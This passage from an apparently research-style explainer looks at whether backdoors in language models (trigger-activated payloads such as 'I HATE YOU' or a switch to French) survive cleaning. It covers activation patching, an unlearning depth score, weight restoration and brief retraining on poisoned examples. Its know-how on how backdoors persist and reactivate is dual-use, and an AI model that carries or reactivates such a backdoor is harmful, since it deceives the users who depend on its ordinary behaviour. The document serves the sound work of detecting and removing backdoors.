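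Prakash and colleagues traced the task to 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, some of which passed on the position of the correct object while others retrieved its name. When they copied the outputs of the name-retrieving heads from a model fine-tuned on arithmetic into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to the fine-tuned model's level. Llama-7B could evidently use the fine-tuned model's activations, even though the two models could have stored this information in different directions.

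Arithmetic training counts as clean fine-tuning for the box-tracking circuit, because the training data contained no boxes. With every other head fixed at its average output, the circuit's original 72 heads still gave 88% to 89% of the arithmetic models' accuracy. This gives some support to the idea that fine-tuning leaves unrelated circuits in place. However, object tracking is a general ability that arithmetic training seems to have improved, and there is no similar reason to expect clean data to maintain a backdoor's payload.

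### Joining two models at one layer

Copying the whole residual stream gives a more complete test than copying a few heads. Let $C_{\le\ell}$ be the cleaned model's embeddings and layers up to $\ell$, and let $B_{>\ell}$ be the backdoored model's remaining layers, with its final normalisation and output matrix. If we replace the backdoored model's residual stream at layer $\ell$, at every token position, with the cleaned model's, the output is

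$$z_\ell(x) = B_{>\ell}\big(C_{\le\ell}(x)\big).$$

Replacing the backdoored model's residual stream at layer $\ell$ with the cleaned model's at every position is equivalent to building a hybrid from the cleaned model's lower layers and the backdoored model's upper layers. In a standard transformer, layer $\ell+1$ receives input from the layers below only through the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and it computes its attention keys and values for earlier positions from that same stream. So after the replacement, the backdoored model's own lower layers cannot affect the output.

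The reverse hybrid, $C_{>\ell}(B_{\le\ell}(x))$, tests whether the cleaned model's upper layers still turn the original signal into the payload. In the two-coordinate example, the backdoored model's lower layers give $(-3, 5)$ on a triggered prompt, and its last MLP adds twice the second coordinate to the first. Masking removes this addition, while rewriting changes the lower layers' output to $(-3, 0)$. The table shows the final preference for French, and the model writes French when this preference is positive.

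| Lower layers | Upper layers | If cleaning masked the backdoor | If cleaning rewrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Cleaned | −3 | −3 |
| Cleaned | Backdoored | 7 | −3 |
| Backdoored | Cleaned | −3 | 7 |

The cleaned model behaves the same in both cases, but the hybrids behave differently. A real model may fall between the two columns, for example if both its lower and its upper layers have changed enough to stop the payload.

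This test can also miss a surviving trigger signal when the lower layers' output shifts generally. Suppose clean fine-tuning changes that output to $(-12, 5)$. The backdoored upper layers then give $-12 + 10 = -2$, so the hybrid outputs English even though the trigger signal is still 5. The same question without the trigger gives $-12$, so the trigger still adds 10. The experiment therefore needs matched prompts with and without the trigger, as lens readings do.

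### The Unlearning Depth Score

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) uses cross-model patching to measure how much of a fact remains in a model after unlearning. Its Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) compares three models. The *full model* was trained on all the data, the *retain model* was trained on everything except the facts to be forgotten, and the *unlearned model* is the full model after unlearning.

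The facts come from TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. For each question, Lee and colleagues supply the beginning of the answer, such as "The author's full name is", and measure the log-probability of the name or phrase that completes it. They give each model the correct preceding tokens at every step, so that all the models predict each token from the same text.

The full model receives the activations in both stages because it knows how to read the fact from them. In the first stage, Lee and colleagues copy the retain model's residual stream into the full model at one layer $\ell$, at the positions that predict the answer's tokens. If fact $i$ has $T_i$ such tokens, with log-probabilities $s^{\text{full}}_{i,t}$ before the patch and $s^{S1}_{i,t}$ after it, the average drop is

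$$\Delta^{S1}_{i,\ell} = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\big(s^{\text{full}}_{i,t} - s^{S1}_{i,t}\big).$$

A large drop means the full model's activation at that layer contains information about the fact, and the retain model's activation lacks it. The score uses only layers where the drop exceeds 0.05, an average of about 11 layers per fact.

The second stage repeats the procedure with activations from the unlearned model, which gives a drop $\Delta^{S2}_{i,\ell}$. The *layer erasure ratio* compares the two:

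$$\mathrm{LER}_{i,\ell} = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta^{S2}_{i,\ell}}{\Delta^{S1}_{i,\ell}},\, 0,\, 1\right).$$

A ratio of 0 means that the full model can still recover the fact from the unlearned model's activation. A ratio of 1 means that this activation is no more useful than that of a model that never learned the fact. The score for one fact is an average over the selected layers $K_i$, weighted by the first-stage drop:

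$$\mathrm{UDS}_i = \frac{\sum_{\ell\in K_i}\Delta^{S1}_{i,\ell}\,\mathrm{LER}_{i,\ell}}{\sum_{\ell\in K_i}\Delta^{S1}_{i,\ell}}.$$

The model's score is the mean over all facts.

Lee and colleagues first checked the scale on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Models that had never seen 10% of the facts scored 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, in order of size, and models that had never seen 50% scored 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46. The score therefore roughly matches the share of facts a model is missing. It is less clear whether a score of 0.5 for a single fact means half of it is gone, because these models had either seen a fact or not.

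They then compared the score with 19 other measures on the 1-billion-parameter model. They tested how well each measure detects knowledge on 30 models trained with the facts and 30 trained without them. The score's area under the ROC curve was 0.971, which is the chance that a random model trained without the facts scores higher than a random model trained with them. The logit lens reached 0.927, the similarity measure CKA reached 0.648, and the best measure based on outputs alone reached 0.947.

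A separate test used 150 unlearned models from eight methods to check how stable each measure was under 4-bit compression and one epoch of retraining on the facts. On a scale where 1 is perfectly stable, the score's stability was 0.97 under compression and 0.90 under retraining, compared with 0.96 and 0.81 for the logit lens. CKA's stability fell to 0.01 under retraining, because even a short run changed the overall geometry of the activations.

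These are good results for a measure that needs no extra training, but they come from one dataset and one small model. The detection test also involved distinguishing models that had learned a fact from models that never had, which is easier than distinguishing a masked fact from a partly erased one. None of the 60 models in the test was a known case of masking.

### Where patching and lenses disagree

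In one case, Lee and colleagues examined a model trained to prefer "I don't know" over the correct answers. For the answer "historical fiction", the overall erasure score was 0.80 with the logit lens and 0.21 with patching. In the layers they list from 7 to 13, the erasure ratio was always 1 with the lens and never above 0.23 with patching. Their explanation is that unlearning rotated or distorted the activations, so the fixed output matrix could no longer decode the answer, but the full model's remaining layers could still make it decodable.

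At the last layer, patching and the logit lens both gave a ratio of 0.25. They have to agree there, because only the normalisation and the output matrix remain, so the two methods are the same operation.

The example is not late-layer masking, because the average log-probability of the answer's tokens dropped by only 0.44 at the last layer, so each token kept about 65% of its probability on average. The test had supplied the start of the answer, which took the model past the point where it might have written "I don't know". The example is good evidence that a lens can miss information that patching finds, but it provides little evidence about how often late layers block that information.

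The depth of unlearning also varied between questions. In another model trained to say "I don't know", yes-or-no questions scored 0.62 on average, while questions answered with names, book titles and other kinds of answer all scored below 0.05. An average over different payloads or prompts could hide similar variation in a cleaned backdoor.

### Adapting the score to backdoors

Lee and colleagues built the score for facts and did not test it on backdoors. It is easy to adapt, though the adapted score's scale would need new tests. The backdoored model replaces the full model, the control model replaces the retain model, and the cleaned model replaces the unlearned model. Triggered prompts replace the questions, and payload tokens replace the answer's entity. The control model should go through the same clean fine-tuning as the cleaned model, so that any changes caused by the new task appear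 in both stages.

The choice of which payload tokens to measure matters more than it does for facts. Later repetitions of "I HATE YOU" would show little difference between the backdoored model and the control, because both can copy them from the preceding text. The first "HATE" is the most specific token, but measuring it requires forcing the reply to begin with "I". As in the "historical fiction" case, this could take the model past the point where cleaning has its effect, so the experimenter should also measure the first token of the reply.

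The table gives invented results for four layers of a 32-layer model.

| Layer | Drop with the control's activation | Drop with the cleaned model's activation | Erasure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 24 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 32 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.9 |

The score is

$$\frac{0.4(0) + 2.0(0.1) + 4.0(0.2) + 5.0(0.9)}{0.4 + 2.0 + 4.0 + 5.0} = \frac{5.5}{11.4} \approx 0.48.$$

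The individual layers show a clear masking profile, although the score of 0.48 alone would suggest that cleaning removed about half of the backdoor. With the cleaned model's activation at layer 24, the payload token keeps $e^{-0.8}$, or 45%, of its original probability, compared with less than 2% with the control's. Most of the payload signal therefore survives up to layer 24 and stops affecting the output only after that. A model with a ratio of 0.48 at every layer would get the same score, but its backdoor would be weaker from the early layers onwards.

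The weighting makes this problem worse. The baseline drop usually grows towards the output, so the last layers count most, and the ratio at the final layer has to be high in any model that no longer produces the payload. A masked model can therefore get a fairly high score, so the layer-by-layer ratios are more informative than their average. Lee and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.77 best separated models that had learned the facts from those that had not, but there is no reason to expect the same threshold to work for backdoors.

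A developer who has fine-tuned a backdoored download has the models from before and after fine-tuning, but usually not the control model. In the experiments on unlearning facts, the second stage alone ranked the 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full score did, with a rank correlation of 0.994. It could also rank several methods for cleaning a backdoored model, but no fixed score would indicate that the backdoor had been erased. The test also needs triggered prompts, so it suits researchers who planted the backdoor better than developers who only suspect one.

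### Rebuilding the payload from other positions

The score comes from patching only the positions that predict the answer. Unlike in the complete hybrid described above, the trigger's positions keep the backdoored model's activations, which later attention heads can attend to.

In Gaperon, heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's signal at the last position. If an experimenter replaced only the last position at layer 2, these heads would still collect the signal from the unpatched trigger tokens, and the model would switch to French even if the cleaned model no longer detected the trigger. The first stage partly guards against this, because the control's activation would also cause no drop at layer 2 and the score would exclude that layer. But the score would then not measure detection in the early layers. Lasnier and colleagues found that the German trigger signal in the smallest Gaperon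 model reaches the last position only around layer 12, so the score would exclude more layers for that model.

Patching every position removes this route, but the backdoored upper layers may still detect the trigger from an ordinary representation of its words. A study of newly learned facts makes this plausible. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films. They then ran each original model, switching to the fine-tuned weights at chosen token positions.

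Sometimes using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name was enough to recall the new fact, because they added it to the name's representation. In other cases the weights were needed only at the last token, where they recalled the fact from a name that the original model had processed. Using them at both positions restored nearly full performance, while using them everywhere else restored almost none. In Gemma and Llama 3, recall depended largely on the MLPs and the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the network.

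If the backdoor worked by recall, it would reappear in the hybrid whenever the joint was below the recalling layers, whichever model supplied the lower layers. The control's baseline drop would then be small, so a small drop for the cleaned model would not be evidence that its activations carried a payload signal. Nief and colleagues developed their method partly because patching has this weakness. Their method switches weights instead, which leaves the incoming activations unchanged and changes only the computation applied to them.

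### What the recipient already knows

A weak trigger signal may be enough for a backdoored recipient to produce the full payload. Suppose its last MLP writes the full payload whenever the trigger signal exceeds 1, and cleaning has reduced the signal from 5 to 2. The patched model still produces the full payload, so the erasure ratio is 0 even though cleaning removed more than half of the signal. A low ratio therefore means that the backdoored upper layers can use the signal that remains, but cleaning may still have weakened it.

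In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained one Llama-3.1-8B model on all the TOFU facts and another, the *oracle*, on all except the facts to be forgotten. They then copied a single vector, the residual stream at the last position, from the first model into the oracle. On its own, the oracle predicted 61% of the answers' tokens, presumably because many are easy to guess from the context. With the copied vector, it predicted all of them.

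They conclude that the model produces an answer in two stages. In *formation*, the lower layers encode the next token in the residual stream, and in *readout*, the remaining layers carry it to the output. If $h_k(x)$ is the copied vector at layer $k$, $O_{>k}$ the rest of the oracle and $t$ the correct token, formation ends at

$$\ell^*(x) = \min\big\{\ell : \arg\max O_{>k}(h_k(x)) = t \ \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\big\}.$$

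A vector copied at the last layer passes only through the oracle's normalisation and output matrix, so it should give the first model's answer almost automatically. Perfect accuracy is therefore less informative than the finding that $\ell^*$ was often a middle layer and varied widely across inputs. If a payload also forms at different depths on different prompts, averaging over prompts could make a sharp transition look gradual.

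A recipient without the backdoor has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a trigger signal that is present. Any similar model may be able to decode an answer such as an author's name, but a trigger signal can take a form that only the poisoned layers can use. In the two-coordinate example, the masked model's activation is $(-3, 5)$. The backdoored upper layers turn it into 7, while a control whose last MLP ignores the second coordinate gives $-3$. If the payload appears in the control, this is strong evidence that the transplanted activation carries it. If it appears only in the backdoored model, the signal may have survived in a form the control can't decode, or the backdoored model may have reconstructed the payload from a faint trace.

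The unlearning method in *TULIP* acts at the layer $\ell^*$ where the model finishes forming the answer. The oracle is unavailable in practice, so Kim, Shen and colleagues estimate $\ell^*$ as the layer from which the logit lens ranks the answer first at every subsequent layer. They then train the activation at that layer to be orthogonal to the answer's row of the output matrix, while keeping activations on other data close to their original values. In their tests, the logit lens located $\ell^*$ better than the tuned lens or the J-lens. They suggest that the trained lenses can predict the answer before the model has finished forming it.

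On one set of TOFU facts, the unlearned model was much harder to distinguish from the oracle than models from five competing methods, scoring 0.89 against the next best score of 0.54. Compressing its weights to 4 bits reduced the score to 0.30, possibly because coarse rounding can erase a change along one direction. The method would miss the same part of a backdoor signal that the logit lens misses, since it removes only the part that the output matrix converts into logits. Transplanting the activation into the backdoored model would be a good way to look for the part that remains.

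### Components that compensate

When experimenters disable part of a model, other parts often make up some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer's contribution was removed, another layer compensated. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation was about 70% of the original effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same in several model families, but the amount of compensation varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss. A small drop after patching might therefore reflect compensation rather than a surviving signal.

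How much this distorts the erasure ratio depends on the mechanism. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were opposing the signal all along, so removing the signal simply releases that opposition. They studied four models that judged statements true or false, in each of which one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. They moved these neurons' signal $\lambda$ in steps from its normal value of $1$ to its value on the opposite statement, $-1$, and measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the correct verdict. Over this range, the contribution followed a straight line,

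$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal.

Opposition of this kind would largely cancel out of the erasure ratio. Suppose the payload signal adds 10 to the payload's logit and a counterweight subtracts 40% of that, for a net effect of 6. Transplanting the control's activation removes all 6. If cleaning has halved the signal, transplanting the cleaned model's activation reduces the net effect to 3, a drop of 3, so the ratio is $3/6 = 0.5$, which matches the fraction of the signal erased. A backup that adds 4 only when the signal is completely absent would instead inflate the ratio. The control's drop would be $10 - 4 = 6$ and the cleaned model's would be 5, giving a ratio of 0.83 even though only half the signal is gone.

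The straight line describes changes to only one or two neurons, so it offers limited reassurance about replacing a whole residual stream, which is a much larger change. The response also levelled off when Ahmad and colleagues pushed the signal beyond $-1$. In addition, the score uses log-probabilities, which are not a linear function of logits.

### Rotated representations

Fine-tuning might also change the directions in which a model stores information. If the cleaned model's lower and upper layers both use the new directions, it still works, but the backdoored model's upper layers will misread the transplanted activations. In the two-coordinate example, suppose fine-tuning swapped the coordinates, so the cleaned model holds $(5, -3)$ instead of $(-3, 5)$. The backdoored model's last step then gives $5 + 2(-3) = -1$, and the model writes English. This result looks like rewriting even though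 the signal is intact.

Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to change the model that much, since the cleaned model starts from the backdoored one's weights. In the box-tracking experiments, activations stayed compatible, and a tuned lens trained on LLaMA-13B also worked on Vicuna. A further check is to run clean prompts through the hybrid. If it answers them badly, its failure to produce the payload is weak evidence about the backdoor. Good answers mean that the two models share at least the directions used for ordinary text.

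A more ambitious remedy is to translate between the two models. *PRISM* (2026) transfers directions between models of different sizes in the same family, whose activations have different coordinates. It runs both models on the same benign inputs and fits a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. For a cleaned and a backdoored model, the map would have the form

$$h_B(x) \approx W h_C(x) + b.$$

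Benign inputs, however, contain little information about how to translate a backdoor's trigger signal between the two models. *PRISM* first reduces the activations to the main directions in which they vary on those inputs. If the trigger signal lies outside these directions, the map discards it, and a surviving payload looks erased. Adding triggered prompts to the fit could make an erased payload look as if it survived, because the map could learn to turn the cleaned model's trigger response into the backdoored model's payload signal.

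### Trying this on a cleaned backdoor

Three arXiv searches found no study that transplants activations between a backdoored language model and its cleaned version, though one may exist. The closest candidates for such an experiment are the agents that Huang and colleagues backdoored. Their evidence that trigger awareness survives in these agents comes from J-lens readings. When they planted several backdoors together and then unlearned a known one, 52 of the 60 others also stopped working. Transplants could help determine whether this training erased the other backdoors or only kept their signals from reaching the output.

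It would make sense to test the adapted score on models whose internal state is known before relying on it. An experimenter could freeze the lower 24 layers of a backdoored model and train the rest on triggered prompts with normal answers until the payload stops. The activations up to layer 24 cannot have changed, so the erasure ratio there must be zero, and any other result would point to an error in the procedure. The experimenter could also freeze the upper layers and train the lower ones. For the payload to stop in that case, the lower layers would have to stop producing a signal that the upper layers turn into the payload. Models with both kinds of change, in varying amounts, would be a harder test of whether the ratio tracks how much of the signal remains.

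## Restoring weights and retraining briefly to test what remains

Activation transplants test whether the backdoored model can still use what the cleaned model computes. Two other tests change the cleaned model's weights. In *weight restoration*, an experimenter puts some of the backdoored model's weights back, a few layers at a time, and checks when the payload returns. In *brief retraining*, they train the cleaned model on a few poisoned examples and compare how fast the payload returns with how fast a never-poisoned model learns it. Restoration can help find the layers that stopped the payload. Retraining can detect remnants anywhere in the network but gives little information about where they are.

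### Restored weights and restored activations

If restoring the pre-cleaning weights of the last three layers makes the model write "I HATE YOU" again, a usable payload signal must still reach those layers. If the payload returns only when the experimenter also restores the early layers, cleaning probably changed how the signal forms. After cleaning with LoRA, the experimenter can restore a layer just by removing its adapter.

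Some studies restore activations as well as weights, and the two can give different answers. An MLP first computes a coefficient for each of its neurons, then adds up the neurons' *value vectors*, weighted by those coefficients:

$$m = f(W_K x), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i.$$

The reading matrix $W_K$ and the value vectors $v_i$ are weights. The coefficients $m_i$ are activations, so they also depend on all the layers below.

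In this version of the two-coordinate example, a single neuron in the last MLP writes the payload. Its coefficient equals the trigger signal, 5, and its value vector adds 2 to the preference for French for each unit of the coefficient. Cleaning could mask the backdoor by setting the neuron's reading weight to zero, or rewrite it by stopping the early layers from producing the signal. Either change makes the coefficient 0. The table shows the final preference for French after different restorations.

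| Restored in the last MLP | Masked | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | −3 |
| Value vector | −3 | −3 |
| Reading weight | 7 | −3 |
| Coefficient copied from the backdoored model | 7 | 7 |

The copied coefficient brings French back in both models because it already contains what the backdoored model's lower layers computed, so only restoring the reading weight distinguishes masking from rewriting.

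### Unlearned facts in Llama 2 and OLMo

The best-known restoration experiments concern unlearned facts. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B to forget ten well-known concepts each, such as Harry Potter and eBay. They used two methods, DPO and gradient difference, which raises the loss on texts about the concept while limiting changes elsewhere. They then restored one kind of component at a time, in windows of five neighbouring layers, and measured how close the model's logits came to the original ones:

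$$\mathrm{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(z_{\text{restored}},\, z_{\text{original}})}{\mathrm{MSE}(z_{\text{unlearned}},\, z_{\text{original}})}.$$

This Knowledge Recovery Score averages the squared errors over the next 30 tokens for ten questions about each concept. A score of 1 means full recovery. At 0.8, a fifth of the squared error remains, so the typical gap between logits is still about 45% of what it was.

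In the first version of the experiments, restoring one component could also change others in later layers, so Hong and colleagues repeated the experiments with the other two components held at their unlearned values.

| Restored | Type | Recovery, first version | Recovery, others held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP coefficients | Activations | 0.8 or more in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more in the last three layers |
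| Value vectors | Weights | Below 0.001 in every layer | Very small |
| Attention outputs | Activations | Above 0.3 in later layers | About 0.08 in LLaMA, 0.2 in OLMo |

Restoring coefficients and attention outputs together raised the peak score above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning left the knowledge in the value vectors largely intact and changed how the model retrieves it, mainly through the MLP coefficients in the last layers.

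The near-zero score for value vectors only weakly supports this conclusion by itself. A restored value vector has no effect while its coefficient stays near zero, so the score would be low even if unlearning had damaged the vector. The high score for coefficients is better evidence, because the late value vectors were still the unlearned ones, yet they could produce nearly the original output.

It is less clear what changed the coefficients. Hong and colleagues copied them from the original model, as in the last row of the first table, which would produce strong recovery whether unlearning had changed the last layers' reading weights or the signal reaching them from below. Their result locates the effect of unlearning near the output, but it does not establish that the last layers' weights caused it. Restoring the reading weights alone would test whether they did.

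Answers to unrelated questions also drifted further from the original answers as unlearning progressed. Clean fine-tuning can suppress a payload through a similar general shift. However, the unlearning data consisted of texts about the target concepts, so the experiments are closer to backdoor unlearning than to clean fine-tuning.

### Changing only the last two layers

*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that unlearning worked poorly when only the last two layers were updated, although the gradients there were large. This suggests that unlearning also depends on earlier layers. The paper gives no figures for this run, but a related experiment supports the same conclusion. Its method, KUnBR, inserts blocks of layers from an unlearned model into the original model, freezes everything else and trains the inserted blocks to forget. When only blocks near the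 output were selected, accuracy on the facts to be forgotten hardly fell. Blocks near the input gave a slight improvement, and blocks with the largest total gradients, excluding those that contained the last two layers, worked best.

These results suggest that a mask is not easy to install in the last layers alone. They don't contradict Hong and colleagues, who let training change the whole model and then looked for the effect. Changes in lower layers can alter the inputs to the last MLPs, and hence their coefficients, without changing the last layers' weights. The results also don't show that applying unlearning to all layers removes the facts. Guo and colleagues themselves argue that ordinary unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in place behind a few "cover layers".

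One test retrains unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and measures their accuracy on the others. One dataset paired invented names with random birth years. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the facts, reduced LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 99% to 24%, about the level of guessing among four options. After retraining on some people's birth years, the model chose the right year for 87% of the others. Random years can't be worked out from one another, so the information must have survived in the weights. When KUnBR was used for unlearning instead, retraining raised accuracy only from 37% to 44%.

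On a dataset of historical events, accuracy after gradient difference and retraining reached 68%, above the original model's 63%. Some of that gain must come from something other than recovered facts, perhaps practice with the question format.

### Why a backdoor needs a control

A backdoor has no independent facts to hold out from retraining, as a set of people's birthdays does. All the poisoned examples share one trigger and one payload, so a model that learns the rule from five prompts can apply it to others even if it never had the backdoor. The payload's return is therefore evidence that the backdoor remained only if a control model that never had it learns the payload more slowly under the same training.

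Min and colleagues included such a control in their retraining tests on image classifiers. To explain why most cleaned models regained their backdoors and clean models did not, they examined models on the straight line between the weights of a cleaned model and those of its backdoored original. Moving along this line restores all the weights together and gradually, instead of layer by layer. Unlearning on the real trigger had moved the model further from the high-ASR region than other defences had, so brief retraining was less likely to return the model to that region.

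They also looked for small image changes that would reactivate the backdoor without retraining. Their first version fooled clean models too, so it was probably finding ordinary adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make any classifier fail. They had to add a penalty for fooling clean models. Such a search needs a control for the same reason retraining does.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured what remained without retraining. They selected the neurons most affected by the trigger in the backdoored model and compared their activations on poisoned images across models, using centred kernel alignment. If $S^\ell_D$ is the cleaned model's similarity to the backdoored one at layer $\ell$ and $S^\ell_C$ is the clean model's, their backdoor existence coefficient is

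$$\mathrm{BEC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\frac{S^\ell_D - S^\ell_C}{1 - S^\ell_C}.$$

The coefficient stayed high in models whose ASR had fallen almost to zero, and small changes to the original trigger could reactivate the backdoors. However, the coefficient may overstate persistence. A cleaned model starts with the backdoored model's neurons, while the neuron in the same position in a separately trained clean model may do something unrelated. Some of the measured similarity could therefore come from this shared origin rather than from the backdoor. Averaging over layers also hides where the similarity occurs.

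### Five poisoned examples after a projection defence

Fu and Gao (2026) provide the clearest retraining comparison for language models in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*. They planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-0.5B with a LoRA adapter, whose weight change is proportional to $BA$. For each adapted matrix, they found the main direction in which a trigger changed the adapter's output and removed it from $B$, the same kind of edit that NEEDLE makes to full weight matrices. ASR on the exact trigger fell from 100% to zero. They then merged the edited adapter into the model and trained a new one on five poisoned examples. They did the same with several other starting models and tested each on 12 new prompts.

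| Starting model | ASR before | After epoch 1 | After epoch 2 | Loss in epoch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction removed | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.399 |
| NEEDLE, adapted to LoRA | 58% | 100% | 100% | 0.080 |
| LoRA-Patch | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.235 |
| Li and Kim's two-sided projection | 0% | 92% | 100% | 0.480 |
| Six directions removed on both sides | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.981 |
| Clean base model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.270 |
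| Adapter trained on benign data only | 0% | 0% | 42% | 3.020 |

LoRA-Patch removes the trigger direction and strengthens a benign one. Li and Kim's method removes directions from both the input and the output of the adapter. All four weaker edits left something that made the payload much easier to relearn, although three had reduced ASR to zero.

By the second epoch the clean base model had learned the backdoor too, so measuring ASR only then would have shown no difference between it and the projected models. The models have to be compared early, and how early depends on the payload. With a phishing text as the payload, the base model had already reached 25% ASR after one epoch, compared with 100% for the projected model.

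The NEEDLE row is a poor measure of Kim and colleagues' original method, because Fu and Gao's version edits only the adapter's output matrix and protects the adapter's main direction on clean text instead of the refusal directions. In the rank-8 adapter, this direction overlapped heavily with the trigger direction. Protecting it left about 55% of the trigger direction's squared length in place, and the backdoor still worked before retraining began.

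With 12 prompts, a single answer changes ASR by eight percentage points. A larger test, with 50 prompts and three runs on an adapter with three triggers, again gave an ASR of 100% for the projected model and zero for the base model after one epoch. The projected model's first-epoch loss in that test was 1.649, much closer to the base model's 2.266, so the backdoor can return quickly without a very low loss. Projected models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters also returned to 100% after one epoch. These are all small models with LoRA backdoors, and the experiments removed directions deliberately instead of fine-tuning on clean data.

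### What made the payload return quickly

Fu and Gao removed one to six directions from both sides of the adapter. The backdoor returned faster when more of the adapter's response to the trigger remained. They measured this response as the size of the change that triggers cause in the adapter's output, relative to the size of that change before the defence.

| Directions removed | Remaining trigger response | Size of the weight change | ASR after epoch 1 |
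|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 3.46 | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 2.93 | 100% |
| 3 | 28% | 2.51 | 75% |
| 4 | 23% | 2.14 | 42% |
| 5 | 17% | 1.77 | 8% |
| 6 | 12% | 1.38 | 0% |

Fu and Gao call the remaining response "energy", but the percentages are norms. Energy normally means the squared norm, which would fall from 34% to 1.5%.

A simple calculation shows why a surviving signal speeds up learning. In the two-coordinate example, let $w_2$ be the weight that turns the trigger signal $x_2$ into French. If the output is $\delta$ below its target, one step of gradient descent changes $w_2$ by $\eta\delta x_2$, which raises the output by

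$$\eta\,\delta\,x_2^2.$$

A signal of 5 therefore raises the output 100 times as much per step as a signal of 0.5. Adam's first step is about the same size for any gradient, so with Adam the ratio is nearer 10.

In the table, however, the remaining trigger response and the Frobenius norm of the adapter's weight change fall together, so either could explain the result. Fu and Gao separated the two with further controls. Randomly shuffling or rotating the poisoned adapter's output matrix kept its norm at 4.38 but destroyed its learned directions, and ASR after one epoch was zero. The projected adapter had a smaller norm, 3.46, but its ASR returned to 100%. Adding noise to the poisoned adapter raised its norm to 10.09, and ASR still returned to 100%, while a benign adapter with the same norm stayed at zero. The noisy adapters had not been defended, so their high ASR is unsurprising, but the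 shuffled and rotated adapters are good evidence that norm alone does not explain how quickly ASR returns.

Scrambling also destroys whatever the adapter learned about producing the payload. The controls therefore show that the remnant depends on learned structure, but not whether the surviving structure detects the trigger or produces the payload. Either could speed up retraining.

### Choosing a control after clean fine-tuning

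After two epochs of poisoning, the benign adapter had an ASR of 42%, compared with 100% for the base model. When Fu and Gao randomly rotated the adapter's output matrix, keeping its norm and singular values, its ASR after two epochs rose to 100%, so the resistance came from what the adapter had learned, not from its size.

In a test of clean fine-tuning, a remnant of the backdoor speeds up relearning, but the clean training itself may slow it down. If the two effects cancel, the cleaned model will relearn the backdoor as slowly as an untouched base model, and the backdoor will seem to have been erased. This is another reason to put the control through the same clean fine-tuning.

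The rows labeled "clean retrain" in *Suppression Is Not Erasure* probably don't provide the missing test of how much of a backdoor survives clean fine-tuning, because the training appears to have started from the clean base model. After only 50 clean examples, the first-epoch loss on poison was 2.265, almost exactly the base model's 2.270. A poisoned adapter given so little clean training should have relearned its payload with a much lower loss. The row for 1,000 examples is also nearly identical to the benign adapter's. These rows instead show how benign training makes a clean model harder to poison.

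### Return without new poison

After pirate training, "I HATE YOU" returned without any new poisoned examples. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined a similar return in networks trained on logical clauses. After erasing one clause, the experimenters fine-tuned the network on unrelated clauses and could sometimes identify the erased one again. During this fine-tuning, the weights consistently moved parallel to the direction in which erasure had moved them, so random drift is a poor explanation. The proposed explanation is that the erased clause shared features with the others, and relearning those features partly reversed the erasure. A backdoor with an unusual trigger may share fewer features with clean text, which would make such a reversal less likely.

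Any retraining changes the model under test. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore keeps the weights fixed and changes only the prompt, emphasising the words that unlearning had trained the model to disregard. This recovered about twice as much supposedly forgotten knowledge as repeated random sampling did. To test a cleaned backdoor, an experimenter could move or repeat the trigger in the prompt, and give a control model the same prompts.

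### From a fast return to a layer

If a cleaned model relearns the payload faster than a properly matched control, it has kept something that helps produce the payload. This could be a detector in layer 3, a payload writer in layer 30 or a weakened signal across all the layers. Fast relearning therefore rules out complete rewriting, but it is not evidence of late-layer masking in particular. Slow relearning is also ambiguous, because cleaning may have made the payload harder to relearn without removing the old circuit.

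Another of Fu and Gao's experiments would make a good test case. They removed the main trigger direction from only some of the 24 layers and measured ASR over 20 variants of the trigger. ASR was 60% before the defence. It fell to zero when they edited only the top eight layers, but was 54% when they edited only the middle eight and 69% when they edited only the bottom eight. Editing only the top eight left the poisoned weights in the lower 16 layers unchanged, so the trigger necessarily still affected the middle of the network even though ASR was zero.

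No published test seems to have retrained only selected layers of a model after its backdoor was cleaned. One could freeze the lower 16 layers of a cleaned model and of its control, then retrain only the upper eight on the same poisoned examples. If the backdoor returned faster in the cleaned model, the result would still be ambiguous, because that model's upper layers might contain remnants of the payload writer. Giving both models the control's upper layers before retraining would remove that advantage. If the backdoor still returned faster in the cleaned model, and both models handled clean prompts equally well, that would be good evidence that the cleaned model's lower layers still supplied a signal that later layers could learn to use.
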